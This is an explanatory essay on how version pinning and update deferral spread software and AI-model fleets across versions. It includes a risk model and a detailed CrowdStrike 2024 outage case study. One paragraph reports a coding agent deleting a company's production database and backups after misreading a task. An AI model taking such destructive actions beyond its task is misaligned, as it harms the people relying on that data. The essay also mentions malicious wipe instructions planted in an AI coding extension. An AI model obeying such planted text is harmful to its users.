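# Version pinning and customer-controlled update timing as protection against simultaneous failure

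## What pinning and deferral control, and three ways a fleet fails together

Version pinning means fixing a piece of software to one named version until its operator changes it. Deferral lets updates arrive, but only a set time after their release. Companies use both settings for security programs, operating systems, code libraries and AI models, usually so that any faults in a new release show up on other people's machines first. Because companies choose different settings, there is also an unintended side effect: the running copies of a product are spread over several versions at any given time, so a fault in one version need not hit all of them together.

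The side effect matters because copies of a program tend to make the same mistake under the same conditions. Suppose several thousand companies use AI agents (models that can act on files and databases through software tools) for their bookkeeping, and all these agents run on the same model. The model has a defect that makes it treat an invoice with an empty customer field as test data and delete the table that holds it. One night a popular billing program exports its invoices with that field empty, and thousands of agents delete their companies' invoice tables before anyone is at work. Human bookkeepers would also make mistakes with this export, but their mistakes would vary and wouldn't all happen on the same day.

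Single agents have already done damage of this sort. In April 2026 a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 misread a routine task and deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with all its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

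That was one agent at one company, but many more could share a fault because the market is concentrated. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, put the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at about 80%. They expect that a flaw at any of the three could quickly reach every application that depends on its models. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can call, warns that one bad update to a common model could set off failures across financial systems or critical infrastructure.

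*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), a monograph that applies the mathematics of bank risk to AI agents, derives a lower bound on the expected shortfall (the average loss in the worst outcomes) of a group of agents that share a model. Adding more agents does not reduce this bound. The result assumes that all the agents use the same model. Agents pinned to different versions share some faults but not others, and any protection customers get from choosing when to update comes from the faults their agents don't share.

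### What the settings govern

A fleet here means all running copies of one product or model, across all customers. Some vendors use the word only for one customer's machines.

A strict pin holds a copy on one version indefinitely. Security vendors offer something less strict. CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that runs on each protected computer and watches for attacks. The company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that a customer can put any group of its machines on the newest sensor release (N), the one before it (N-1) or the one before that (N-2). A machine on N-1 still moves up whenever a new release comes out, so it gets each release one release cycle late.

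Microsoft's *What are Windows Update client policies?* defines the deferral period as the number of days after an update's release before Windows Update offers it to a device. In an example from Microsoft's *Configure Windows Update client policies*, a feature update released in September installs in October under a 30-day deferral. Microsoft caps the delay at 365 days for feature updates and 30 days for quality updates, the regular releases that include security fixes. It also has a category of updates that nobody can defer.

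An AI model usually runs on the provider's computers, and the customer's software calls it over the internet by a name that also selects the version. Some names identify a snapshot, a model version that the provider says will stay fixed. Others are aliases, which the provider can point to a newer snapshot at any time. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of bad habits in programs that call language models, compares the alias *gpt-4o* with the snapshot *gpt-4o-2024-11-20*. Under the alias, the model's weights, prompts and safety filters can change without notice.

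An alias also moves all its users to a new model at the same time. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company moved the alias *chat-latest* to a new snapshot on 7 October 2026 and again on 24 November, so everyone calling that alias changed models on those dates without editing their code. OpenAI's *API Overview* warns that prompting behaviour may change between snapshots and recommends pinned versions for anyone who needs consistency.

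Customers cannot reliably tell an alias from a snapshot by whether its name includes a date. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, *claude-sonnet-4-5* is an alias, while *claude-sonnet-4-6* is a snapshot. *Silent Updates* (2026) surveyed nine AI providers and found that all nine expose versioned names, five document a name that customers can pin, and only two publish a central list showing which snapshot each alias currently points to. A customer may therefore use an alias believing it has pinned a model, and its model will then change at the same time as that of everyone else on the alias.

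None of these settings controls everything that reaches a running copy. Many vendors also deliver rules, data or configuration through a content channel, separately from program versions. CrowdStrike's channel files, for example, carry detection rules to the sensor and change far more often than the sensor program because they are meant to keep up with new attacks. For AI providers, the counterpart is the serving layer, the systems around a model's weights that help shape its output. Anthropic promises fixed weights for each model ID but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic (the step that picks each next word) can change over time, occasionally with small effects on behaviour.

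### Staging by the vendor and timing by the customer

Two different parties can spread an update over time, and it is easy to credit one with the other's work.

Staging is the vendor's decision about who receives an update first. *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), joint guidance from the American agencies CISA and FBI and Australia's ACSC, describes the usual order. The new version goes first to the vendor's own staff, then to a small group of customers or systems in a canary deployment. The vendor then widens the release step by step, ideally with an emergency stop available.

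Customer timing is each customer's decision about when to take a version that the vendor already offers. CrowdStrike first stages its sensor releases, from its own staff to early adopters to general availability. Customers then choose between the latest version (N) and the two before it (N-1 and N-2).

A vendor that stages a release well can see trouble across all the early recipients and halt the release for everybody, while a customer can halt it only for itself. But staging normally ends with the new version available to the whole fleet, perhaps within days, so a fault that takes three weeks to show would appear too late for staging to catch. Customer timing can keep the fleet on a mix of versions for months. It also does not depend on one company's judgment, so if the vendor skips a stage, customers who wait still have some protection, provided the fault is in the new version itself.

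Deferring an update protects a customer only if someone else runs it first. If every customer chose N-1, no large population would run a new release until the day it became N-1, and then every customer would install it at once. Similarly, if everyone defers updates by 30 days, a faulty one still reaches them all at about the same time, unless the vendor's own testers or early adopters find the fault during the delay. The fleet benefits only if customers update at different times. An organisation can also stagger updates across its own machines, and Microsoft describes grouping devices by deferral period so that a small pool updates first and the rest follow once those devices have run without trouble.

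The government agencies are lukewarm about N-1. They tell vendors to let customers control the deployment schedule, but warn that staying on older versions can bring unmanaged risks, especially when an update fixes a security hole. They prefer that vendors release updates more carefully, so that customers have less reason to wait. This is sound advice for vendors, but it gives customers little help when a vendor's process fails.

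### Three kinds of failure

Whether letting customers control update timing helps depends on how a fault reaches the copies it damages. The cases in later sections involve three kinds of fault: new-version faults, latent faults and channel faults.

A new-version fault (a) begins when a customer installs the version that contains it. Suppose version 8 of an appointment-booking program confuses the day with the month. Clinics that install it on Monday start booking patients on the wrong dates that day. If the vendor withdraws version 8 on Wednesday, clinics still on version 7 never have the fault. Customer-controlled timing can therefore keep clinics from all failing together, as long as the fault is noticed before the later clinics update.

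In a similar case in July 2025, an attacker got malicious code into version 1.84.0 of Amazon's AI coding assistant for the Visual Studio Code editor. SC Media reported that the code was an instruction for the assistant to "clean a system to a near-factory state", and that developers had installed the extension more than 964,000 times across all versions. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that a syntax error kept the code from running, and that Amazon withdrew the release and issued 1.85.0. It lists 1.84.0 as the only affected version. A developer who waited a little before updating would have skipped the malicious version, although the attacker's syntax error also protected those who updated immediately.

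A latent fault (b) is a defect in running software that has no effect until something triggers it. Suppose versions 5 to 8 of a warehouse program all fail on order numbers of more than nine digits, but nobody notices because no such numbers exist yet. When a large online marketplace switches to ten-digit numbers at midnight on 1 March, every warehouse on any of those four versions stops at once, even though the customers chose their versions at different times and for different reasons. Only warehouses on version 4 or earlier, which predate the defect, keep working. The bookkeeping agents described earlier would fail in the same way if several versions of their model had the same blind spot.

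Trout and colleagues distinguish two sources of mass loss for insurers: single points of failure, such as a flaw at one provider, and correlation, where one outside event harms many independent systems. A latent fault has features of both, because one vendor's defect is present across the whole fleet and an event outside the vendor's control triggers it everywhere. Models from different developers may also share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

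If nobody notices a fault in a new version, it becomes a latent fault once most of the fleet has adopted that version. Letting customers choose when to update therefore protects the fleet only until the slower customers update.

Deferral can also make a latent fault worse. Attackers can reverse-engineer a published security patch to find the vulnerability it fixes, as CISA, FBI and ACSC note, and then attack systems that haven't installed it. Customers who defer the patch to avoid a bad release all keep the same known vulnerability while they wait, which leaves them exposed to the same attack.

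A channel fault (c) reaches customers by a route that the version setting doesn't control. Suppose a model provider puts a new safety filter in front of all its models, and the filter wrongly blocks any text naming a common painkiller. Pharmacies that call four different snapshots would start getting refusals in the same minute. Pinning would keep the model weights unchanged but wouldn't prevent the refusals. Something similar happened outside AI in July 2024, when a faulty CrowdStrike channel file crashed Windows machines running older sensor versions as well as the newest. Customers can stagger their exposure to channel faults only if the vendor gives the channel its own timing setting. Otherwise, the main defence is for the vendor to release channel updates in stages.

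These kinds of failure can combine. A file delivered through a content channel may trigger a defect that has been in the program for months. The program's version then matters again, but only because copies from before the defect keep working while all the others fail together.

### What to ask of each case

To judge how much customer timing helped in a real failure, one needs to know how much it reduced the exposed share, the fraction of the fleet that a fault can strike before someone stops it. Counting the customers who escaped can overstate the benefit, because some escape for other reasons. Trout and colleagues name two that limit correlated failure at AI providers: each provider runs several model families that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup with a rival provider. If a company escaped by switching to its backup, that doesn't show that its choice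 of version protected it.

Most pins and deferrals eventually end, so one also needs to know what brought the rest of the fleet back onto the same version. A pause on Windows updates expires after 35 days, and the device then checks for the updates it missed. An AI snapshot has a shutdown date, when the provider stops answering requests for it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, barring safety or compliance concerns, and sets 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for *gpt-5-2025-08-07*.

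Notice does not guarantee that customers will move at different times. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined open-source applications and found that four in five genuine migrations away from retired models came after the model had stopped responding. The share was higher where the provider had given less notice. If developers waited until shutdown, applications that had adopted a snapshot over many months would lose it on a single day, and their developers would choose replacements at about the same time.

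## How much staggered adoption reduces simultaneous failure: a worked model

Spreading a fleet over several versions makes it less likely that everything fails at once, but it makes small failures more common. The model below calculates how large this effect is, first for versions with no faults in common and then for versions that share some.

### Versions that fail independently

Suppose a fleet runs several versions of a program, and let wᵢ be the share of machines on version i. Each version fails with probability p in a given month, and when it does, every machine running it fails too. Assume for now that the versions fail independently.

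The fleet then loses a share p of its machines in an average month, however many versions it runs. If p is 1%, the average loss is 1% with one version and also with fifty. The number of versions affects the variance of the loss, which measures how far individual months stray from the average:

variance = p(1 − p) × (w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + …)

The sum in brackets is 1 if all machines run one version, and 1/n if n versions have equal shares. Dividing 1 by the sum therefore gives the effective number of versions, which is the number of equally common versions that would produce the same variance.

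If 50% of a fleet's machines run the newest version, 30% the one before and 20% the one before that, the squared shares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. They add up to 0.38, so the fleet has about 2.6 effective versions (1/0.38). A more uneven split can make this number much smaller. If 90% of the machines ran the newest version and 5% ran each of the others, it would be only 1.2.

With p at 1%, the chances of each outcome in a given month are:

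| Share of the fleet lost | One version | Three versions (50%, 30%, 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 97.03% |
| 20% or 30% | – | 1.96% |
| 50% | – | 0.99% |
| 70% or 80% | – | 0.02% |
| All | 1% | 0.0001% |

The whole fleet fails only if all three versions fail in the same month, and the chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. With a single version, it is one in a hundred. But the chance that at least one version fails in a given month rises from 1% to almost 3%. The chance of losing at least half the fleet stays at about 1%, because one version still runs on half the machines.

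This trade is worth making if one large failure does more harm than several small ones of the same total size. Suppose the machines are the dispensing computers in a city's pharmacies. If 30% of them stop, patients can go to another pharmacy, but if all of them stop, nobody gets medicine until someone repairs the computers.

### Faults that every version has

The one-in-a-million figure holds only if the failures are independent. Three backup pumps, for example, give a plant no protection against a flood that stops all three. The nuclear industry led the work on such common-cause failures, and *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, dates the first guideline on modelling them to 1975.

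The simplest way to include common-cause failures in a calculation is the beta factor. The engineer attributes a fraction β of a component's failure rate to common causes and the rest to causes that affect only that component, as ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains. In this model, a common cause makes every component in the group fail, according to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat call it the de facto standard model because the safety standard IEC 61508 covers it.

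For a fleet, β is the fraction of faults that all versions have in common. If three versions each fail with probability p, the chance of losing the whole fleet is approximately:

βp + ((1 − β)p)³

With β at 0.5 and p at 1%, the first term is 0.5% and the second is about 0.00001%. The chance of total loss is therefore about 0.5%, which is half the chance with a single version and 5,000 times the chance if the versions were independent. Going from three versions to thirty leaves it at about 0.5%, because adding versions shrinks only the second term, which is already negligible.

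Shared faults also reduce the effective number of versions. When p is small, the formula becomes 1 / (β + (1 − β) × the sum of squares). For the fleet above, a β of 0.5 lowers the effective number from 2.6 to 1.4. The effective number can never exceed 1/β, so if half of all faults are shared, a thousand versions reduce the variance no more than two independent ones would.

The beta factor treats each fault as present either in one version or in all of them. Real faults are often in several versions but not all, like the warehouse program's fault in versions 5 to 8. Neighbouring versions usually share more faults than distant ones, so β depends on both the program and the versions the fleet runs.

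### How far a faulty version spreads before someone stops it

The calculation so far assumes that a faulty version affects all its users. In practice, a new version reaches machines gradually, and the vendor may withdraw it before they all install it. Let the adoption curve F(t) be the fraction of the fleet that has installed the version t days after its release. If someone detects the fault and the vendor withdraws the version on day D, the exposed share is F(D).

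Suppose 10% of the fleet installs a new version within a day, 40% within a week and 80% within a month. A fault in that version exposes 10% of the fleet if someone detects it after one day, but 80% if it goes unnoticed for a month. When customers wait longer to install, fewer are exposed before someone detects the fault, as long as detection doesn't slow down equally.

If everyone defers by the same seven days, the curve moves a week later, from F(t) to F(t − 7). If the fault comes to light only on customers' machines, detection also moves a week later, to day D + 7. The exposed share is then F(D + 7 − 7) = F(D), so the same share of the fleet fails as without the deferral.

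Deferral works better if some customers install early and the others wait, but the early group has to be large enough to reveal a fault before the others install. Suppose a fleet has a million machines, a fault crashes one machine in 10,000 each day, and the vendor recognises the problem after ten crash reports. If 100,000 machines install the version at once and the rest wait a week, the vendor gets ten reports on the first day and withdraws the version with 10% of the fleet exposed. If only 10,000 machines install at once, the vendor gets one report a day and has only seven when the other 990,000 machines install the faulty version. About 14,300 early machines would be just enough to reveal the fault within the week. People disagree about whether the customers who wait are free-riding on those who don't.

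An N-1 policy produces a different curve because its delay depends on releases instead of days. When the vendor ships release 9, release 8 becomes N-1, so all N-1 machines move from 7 to 8 at the same time as all N-2 machines move from 6 to 7. If 50% of the fleet is on N, 30% on N-1 and 20% on N-2, a fault that first appears in release 8 reaches 50% of the machines when release 8 ships. If nobody notices it and later releases still contain it, it reaches 80% when release 9 ships and the whole fleet when release 10 ships.

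Unless the vendor staggers delivery, everyone in the N-1 group gets each release at the same time. This matters if cautious customers have different machines from everyone else. Suppose release 8 crashes only on old hospital servers, and all the hospitals that own such servers are on N-1. Months of use on other customers' laptops wouldn't reveal the fault, and the hospitals would all get release 8 on the day release 9 ships.

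The length of the wait also depends on the vendor. If the vendor ships a fix for an unrelated bug two days after release 8 and counts the fix as release 9, N-1 customers get release 8 when it is two days old. A customer with a 30-day deferral would still wait 30 days.

### How often separately written programs fail together

To find a realistic value for β, one can start with programs that share no code. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs every version on the same input and uses the majority answer. The method dates from 1978 but was expensive because each extra version cost about as much as the first. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun experimenting with multiple versions again now that language models have made programs much cheaper to write.

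The method depends on separately written programs failing on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it together. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

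Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right in more than 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates.

The value of β from these results depends on how one counts. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. About 20% of individual failures occurred on a case where at least one other program also failed. At most eight of the 27 programs failed on the same case. Under the strict definition of the beta factor, a common cause makes every program fail, so β was zero in this experiment even though the programs were clearly not independent.

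Most of the shared faults were subtle mathematical mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer overlooked a possible arrangement when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for these faults, and the common faults they had analysed all involved programs from both universities.

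The experiment used students and a single small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Diversity still improved reliability in the experiment, though by less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that systems taking a two-out-of-three vote among these programs were on average ten times as reliable as a single program. In all the controlled experiments they knew of, several versions were on average more reliable than one.

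Eckhardt and Lee had already offered an explanation in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of multiversion software* (1985): some inputs are harder than others for almost any programmer. They define the difficulty of an input as the probability that a newly written program will fail on it. If two teams work separately, the chance that both their programs fail on a random input is:

(average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

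The first term is the probability that the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is zero only if all inputs are equally hard, so in practice separately written programs fail together more often than independent ones would.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with a program that can receive five inputs. One input makes up 99% of use, and no program fails on it. The other four are rare, and a newly written program has a 10% to 70% chance of failing on each, depending on the input. A random program then fails 0.58% of the time. If the failures of two such programs were independent, both would fail together 0.003% of the time. In the example they fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often. When one program fails, the other has a 64% chance of failing too, because the input is probably one of the hard ones.

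*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages. If the inputs that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other, the two programs can in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Successive releases of one product are close to the opposite case, because the same company usually writes them with the same methods and most of the code carries over.

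In 2003, *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*, by Dan Geer and six other security specialists, made this question prominent outside safety engineering. It argued that Microsoft's dominance had created a software monoculture, in which a single attack could reach most of the world's computers, and that customers should run a wider mix of systems. Critics replied that a mix costs more to maintain and gives attackers more ways in. In the three-version fleet above, total loss became 10,000 times less likely but the chance that at least one version fails almost tripled, so both sides had a point. A government worried about a nationwide outage should care more about total loss, while a company whose machines are all connected may care more about a single weak version, because an attacker who gets into one machine can often reach the rest.

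### How many faults successive versions share

Operators who stagger updates get a much weaker form of diversity than Geer and his co-authors had in mind, because the operators' machines all run versions of the same program. Studies of how long security vulnerabilities last give a fairly direct estimate of β for this case. If most vulnerabilities last much longer than the gap between releases, most of those in version N are also in N-1.

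In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied 140 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system. They covered 15 releases about six months apart and traced each vulnerability by hand to the release where it first appeared. They found that 62% were already in the first release studied, and those had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years.

By their counts, staying a release behind would have avoided few vulnerabilities. Leaving aside those fixed during the first release, whose earlier history the data don't cover, 127 of 135 were already present in the previous release, so β is about 0.94 between N and N-1. N-2, about a year older than N, would have had 88% of the vulnerabilities. These figures may be slightly too high, because Ozment and Schechter chose the earliest possible date whenever they were unsure when a vulnerability had appeared.

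A much larger study found similarly long lifetimes. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, estimated the lifetimes of more than 5,000 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects. The average was 1,501 days and the median 1,078. Project averages ranged from 758 days in Chromium, the browser code Google Chrome is based on, to 3,169 days in the network tool Tcpdump. The method's estimates for single vulnerabilities are often wrong by well over a year, but it gives good averages for large samples.

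Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that the lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, in which a vulnerability is equally likely to end on any given day however old it is. For a program whose vulnerabilities last 1,501 days on average, this gives a simple formula for the share of the newest version's vulnerabilities that are also in a version g days older:

β = e^(−g/1501)

A gap of 30 days gives a β of 0.98, six months gives 0.89 and a year gives 0.78. To bring β down to 0.5, a customer would have to stay 1,040 days behind, or nearly three years. Even with Chromium's shorter lifetimes, the gap would have to be about 17 months.

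Later work has found shorter lifetimes, though they still far exceed the usual gap between releases. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD until 2020 and found a median lifetime of 477 days. Firefox put out a new release every six weeks, and its median was 308 days, about seven times as long. The researchers used the latest plausible start date for each vulnerability, which makes lifetimes look shorter. In both programs, a release inherited most of its vulnerabilities from the previous one.

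Ordinary bugs are different, because users tend to notice and report them soon after an update. *An Empirical Study of Dormant Bugs* (Chen, Nagappan and colleagues, 2014) examined 17,187 bugs in 20 open-source Apache Software Foundation projects. In the median version, only 18.9% of the reported bugs came from an earlier version, and for all projects together the figure was 30%. The true share is probably higher, because the study relied on the versions listed in each bug report, and an old bug looks new if the user lists only the version they are using. The bugs that stayed hidden mostly involved rare cases or the program doing things in the wrong order.

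A January 2026 study by Pebblebed matched 125,183 Linux kernel bugs to the changes that introduced them and found that a bug stays hidden for 2.1 years on average. The median is only 0.7 years, according to Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?*, so many bugs are found quickly while a minority survive much longer, the oldest for 20.7 years. The share of bugs found within a year rose from 0% in 2010 to 69% in 2022, but some of this rise may not be real, because the count leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet.

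Putting these values of β into the three-version fleet, still with p at 1%, gives:

| Kind of fault | β | Chance of total loss | Effective number of versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults in common | 0 | 0.0001% | 2.6 |
| Ordinary bugs in Apache projects (Chen and colleagues) | 0.3 | 0.3% | 1.8 |
| Half of faults in common | 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.4 |
| Vulnerabilities in OpenBSD (Ozment and Schechter) | 0.94 | 0.94% | 1.0 |

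The last row slightly overstates the risk, since it treats every vulnerability shared by N and N-1 as also present in N-2. None of the rows applies directly to AI models, because a developer may train a new model from scratch instead of editing the old one.

Staggered updates work fairly well against new-version faults that cause trouble immediately, because these resemble the ordinary bugs. Staying one release behind (N-1) does little against latent faults, which behave more like the vulnerabilities. An OpenBSD user on N-1 who received fixes only with new releases would have avoided 8 of the 135 vulnerabilities and waited about six months longer for fixes to the other 127.

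## CrowdStrike, July 2024: older sensor versions crashed with the newest

On 19 July 2024 a faulty channel file for CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and other organisations worldwide. Every sensor release since February had contained the defect, so machines running one or two versions behind the latest (N-1 and N-2) crashed along with those running the latest.

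### Two ways to update a sensor

The N, N-1 and N-2 policies covered only new releases of the sensor program. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), they did not apply to the detection rules in channel files, which the company sends out several times a day as Rapid Response Content.

The rules depend on templates inside the program. Each template lists the details of an event that a rule can check, and the rule specifies which values should count as suspicious. CrowdStrike calls the templates Template Types and the rules Template Instances. Its engineers can respond quickly to a new attack by writing a rule for an existing template, but they can add a new template only in the next sensor release.

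CrowdStrike also tested the two kinds of update differently. It put each sensor release through manual and automated tests and Microsoft's certification programme before the staged rollout. It checked each new rule mainly with a program called the Content Validator, then sent it to everyone at once. According to the CIO.com article *CrowdStrike failure*, the rules went automatically to every compatible sensor version.

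A customer on N-2 was therefore running a program that was a few months old but received new instructions every day. Providers of AI models can make similar changes to a model without changing its name.

### The missing 21st value

CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of the sensor on 28 February 2024. It contained a new template for detecting attacks that use named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the template's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Any rule that checked the 21st field would make the sensor look for a value that wasn't there.

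For almost five months, until 19 July, every rule that CrowdStrike wrote for this template had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never had to read the field's value.

Wildcards also kept CrowdStrike's tests from exposing the defect. The automated tests for the template used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. On 5 March the company ran a stress test on a range of operating systems, using a rule designed to match any value. It sent customers the first real rule that day and three more between 8 and 24 April, and all four worked as intended.

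On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules in a new version of Channel File 291, and one of them required a particular value in the 21st field. The Content Validator approved it because the validator was also built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. When Windows next notified a sensor of an event that the rule applied to, the sensor read past the end of its list of 20 values and tried to use whatever was in memory there.

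Programmers call this an out-of-bounds read. In an ordinary program, the error usually crashes only that program. But part of the Falcon sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where such an error crashes the whole machine.

The sensor's kernel driver loads early when a computer starts, to catch malware that also starts early. Many machines therefore crashed again when restarted, before they could download the corrected file, and technicians had to repair them one by one.

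Any one of three fixes that CrowdStrike made later would probably have prevented the crash if it had been in place before February. On 19 July, the day of the crash, the company developed a check that compares the number of fields with the number of values whenever it builds a sensor. On 25 July it added code that stops the sensor from reading beyond the end of the list. It also began testing every field with a specific value instead of a wildcard.

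### Why N-1 and N-2 did not help

According to CrowdStrike's *Dashboards to identify Windows hosts impacted by the content update defect* (2024), sensors on version 7.10 and earlier were safe. An N-2 policy would therefore have protected a machine only if N-2 was still version 7.10 or earlier on 19 July.

A CrowdStrike advisory that The Stack reported in late June mentions sensor version 7.15, so that version existed by then. CrowdStrike numbers its releases in sequence, so if 7.15 was still the newest on 19 July, the N, N-1 and N-2 policies pointed to 7.15, 7.14 and 7.13. If CrowdStrike had released 7.16 by that date, each policy pointed one version higher. Either way, every machine on N, N-1 or N-2 had the defect.

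To be on 7.10 that day, a customer would have had to stay at least five releases, or 142 days, behind. Customers had a reason not to, because CrowdStrike recommends staying within N-2 for coverage under its breach warranty, according to Mount Holyoke College's guide to Falcon. The guide also describes a long-term track, with releases only in June and December and 12 months of support. If CrowdStrike already offered that track in 2023, a machine still on the December release would not have crashed, but one that had moved to the June release would have.

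The policies would have worked if the trigger had come sooner. When CrowdStrike sent out the first rule for the new template on 5 March, 7.11 was the newest release, N-1 machines were on 7.10, and N-2 machines were on 7.9. If that rule had required a particular value in the 21st field, only the machines on N would have crashed, or half of the fleet in the worked model.

This protection ended for N-1 machines when CrowdStrike released 7.12, and for N-2 machines when it released 7.13. According to the Mount Holyoke guide, there are about ten releases a year, so an N-2 policy would have kept the defect off machines for roughly ten weeks, but not for the other ten weeks before the crash.

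The advisory from June concerned a similar fault. On the evening of 26 June, American time, CrowdStrike sent out new detection logic that triggered a bug in the sensor's memory scanner. The sensor used all of one processor core, which on an eight-core machine meant 12.5% more load. CrowdStrike withdrew the logic, but customers had to restart the affected machines, and some customers ran systems they could not easily interrupt.

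That bug was in version 7.15 and all earlier versions. As in July, content triggered a latent fault across the sensor versions customers were using. This time an older sensor could have been worse than a newer one, because only a release after 7.15 could have been free of the bug.

Even when the policies point to different versions, an urgent fix can change them all on the same day. Macnica's *CrowdStrike Update for October 2025* (2025), a notice from a Japanese distributor, reports that on 9 October 2025 CrowdStrike issued corrected builds of 7.28, 7.27 and 7.26, assigned them to N, N-1 and N-2, and removed the older builds from the policies. One of the bugs they fixed could make a scan quarantine arbitrary files and had affected all previous supported versions.

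The correction left customers better off, but an N-2 customer who expected code that others had used for two months got a build that was new that day. A mistake in the fix could have reached all three groups at once, whereas the usual synchronised update moves each group to a different release. After the 2024 outage, CrowdStrike likewise prepared a hotfix for every Windows sensor from version 7.11 onwards, for release by 9 August.

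N-1 also seems to be a common choice. The Mount Holyoke guide gives an automatic N-1 policy as the default and says that testing an upcoming release matters less if most groups of machines are on N-1. This makes sense only while enough other customers run N.

### The outage and its costs

Some machines escaped for reasons unrelated to their owners' update policies. CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Machines that were offline for that whole time escaped, whatever sensor version they had. It was shortly after midnight in New York, when many office computers would have been off, but early afternoon in Sydney. Macs and Linux machines also escaped, because the file was only for Windows.

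Microsoft's estimate of 8.5 million affected machines, quoted in SC Media's *CrowdStrike discloses new technical details behind outage*, is less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft said the disruption was wide because many CrowdStrike customers run critical services. The exposed share of CrowdStrike's own fleet must have been far higher than 1%, but calculating it would require the number of Windows machines that ran Falcon that day.

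Recovery took much longer than the 78 minutes. CrowdStrike reported that by the evening of 29 July, ten days after the crash, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so this was close to a full recovery.

Delta Air Lines suffered the most disruption of any American airline. It cancelled about 7,000 flights, disrupting 1.3 million customers' plans, and put its losses at more than $500 million, according to KSL's *Delta sues CrowdStrike over software update that prompted mass flight disruptions*. CrowdStrike and Microsoft have blamed Delta's slow recovery on its outdated systems and its refusal of their help. If they are right, much of the difference between Delta and its competitors came from how quickly each could repair its machines rather than how many crashed.

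Companies are still disputing who should bear such losses. In July 2026, a cyber insurer told a federal court in Illinois that it owed United Airlines nothing for the outage, arguing that third parties had already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

### Delta's lawsuit

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024, and its case depends partly on the difference between the two delivery routes. Delta Air Lines (2024) alleges that it had not enabled automatic updates and that CrowdStrike pushed the faulty file onto the airline's computers anyway. Delta calls this computer trespass, which under Georgia law includes using someone's computer without authority in certain harmful ways.

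Delta's and CrowdStrike's accounts of the settings can both be true. Delta may well have switched off automatic installation of new sensors, but that would not have stopped the channel file of 19 July. Delta's machines must have been running sensor version 7.11 or later, or they would not have crashed, so if Delta had pinned its sensors, it had pinned them to a version with the defect.

The dispute is therefore about what Delta Air Lines refused when it declined automatic updates, and whether CrowdStrike told it that this did not stop content updates. Delta argues that channel files changed the behaviour of a Microsoft-certified kernel driver without a new certification. It says it learned of this only after the outage and would never have agreed to it. It also points out that the files' names end in ".sys", like those of Windows drivers.

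CrowdStrike maintains that Rapid Response Content is configuration data, not code or a kernel driver. It adds that sensors go through certification with the latest channel files, but that certification can't cover a file written months later. However the file is classified, it determined what the driver tried to read, and that was enough to crash the machine.

In a statement to Insurance Journal (2024), CrowdStrike said Delta's claims showed "a lack of understanding of how modern cybersecurity works" and were an attempt to shift the blame for Delta's slow recovery. CrowdStrike filed its own suit in federal court on the same day as Delta, relying on a clause in their contract that limits damages, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *CrowdStrike strikes back against Delta with a lawsuit of its own* (2024).

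On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let the main parts of Delta's case proceed. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that the trespass claim survived because Delta had sufficiently alleged that CrowdStrike knowingly acted without authorisation, "contrary to Delta's election not to receive automatic updates".

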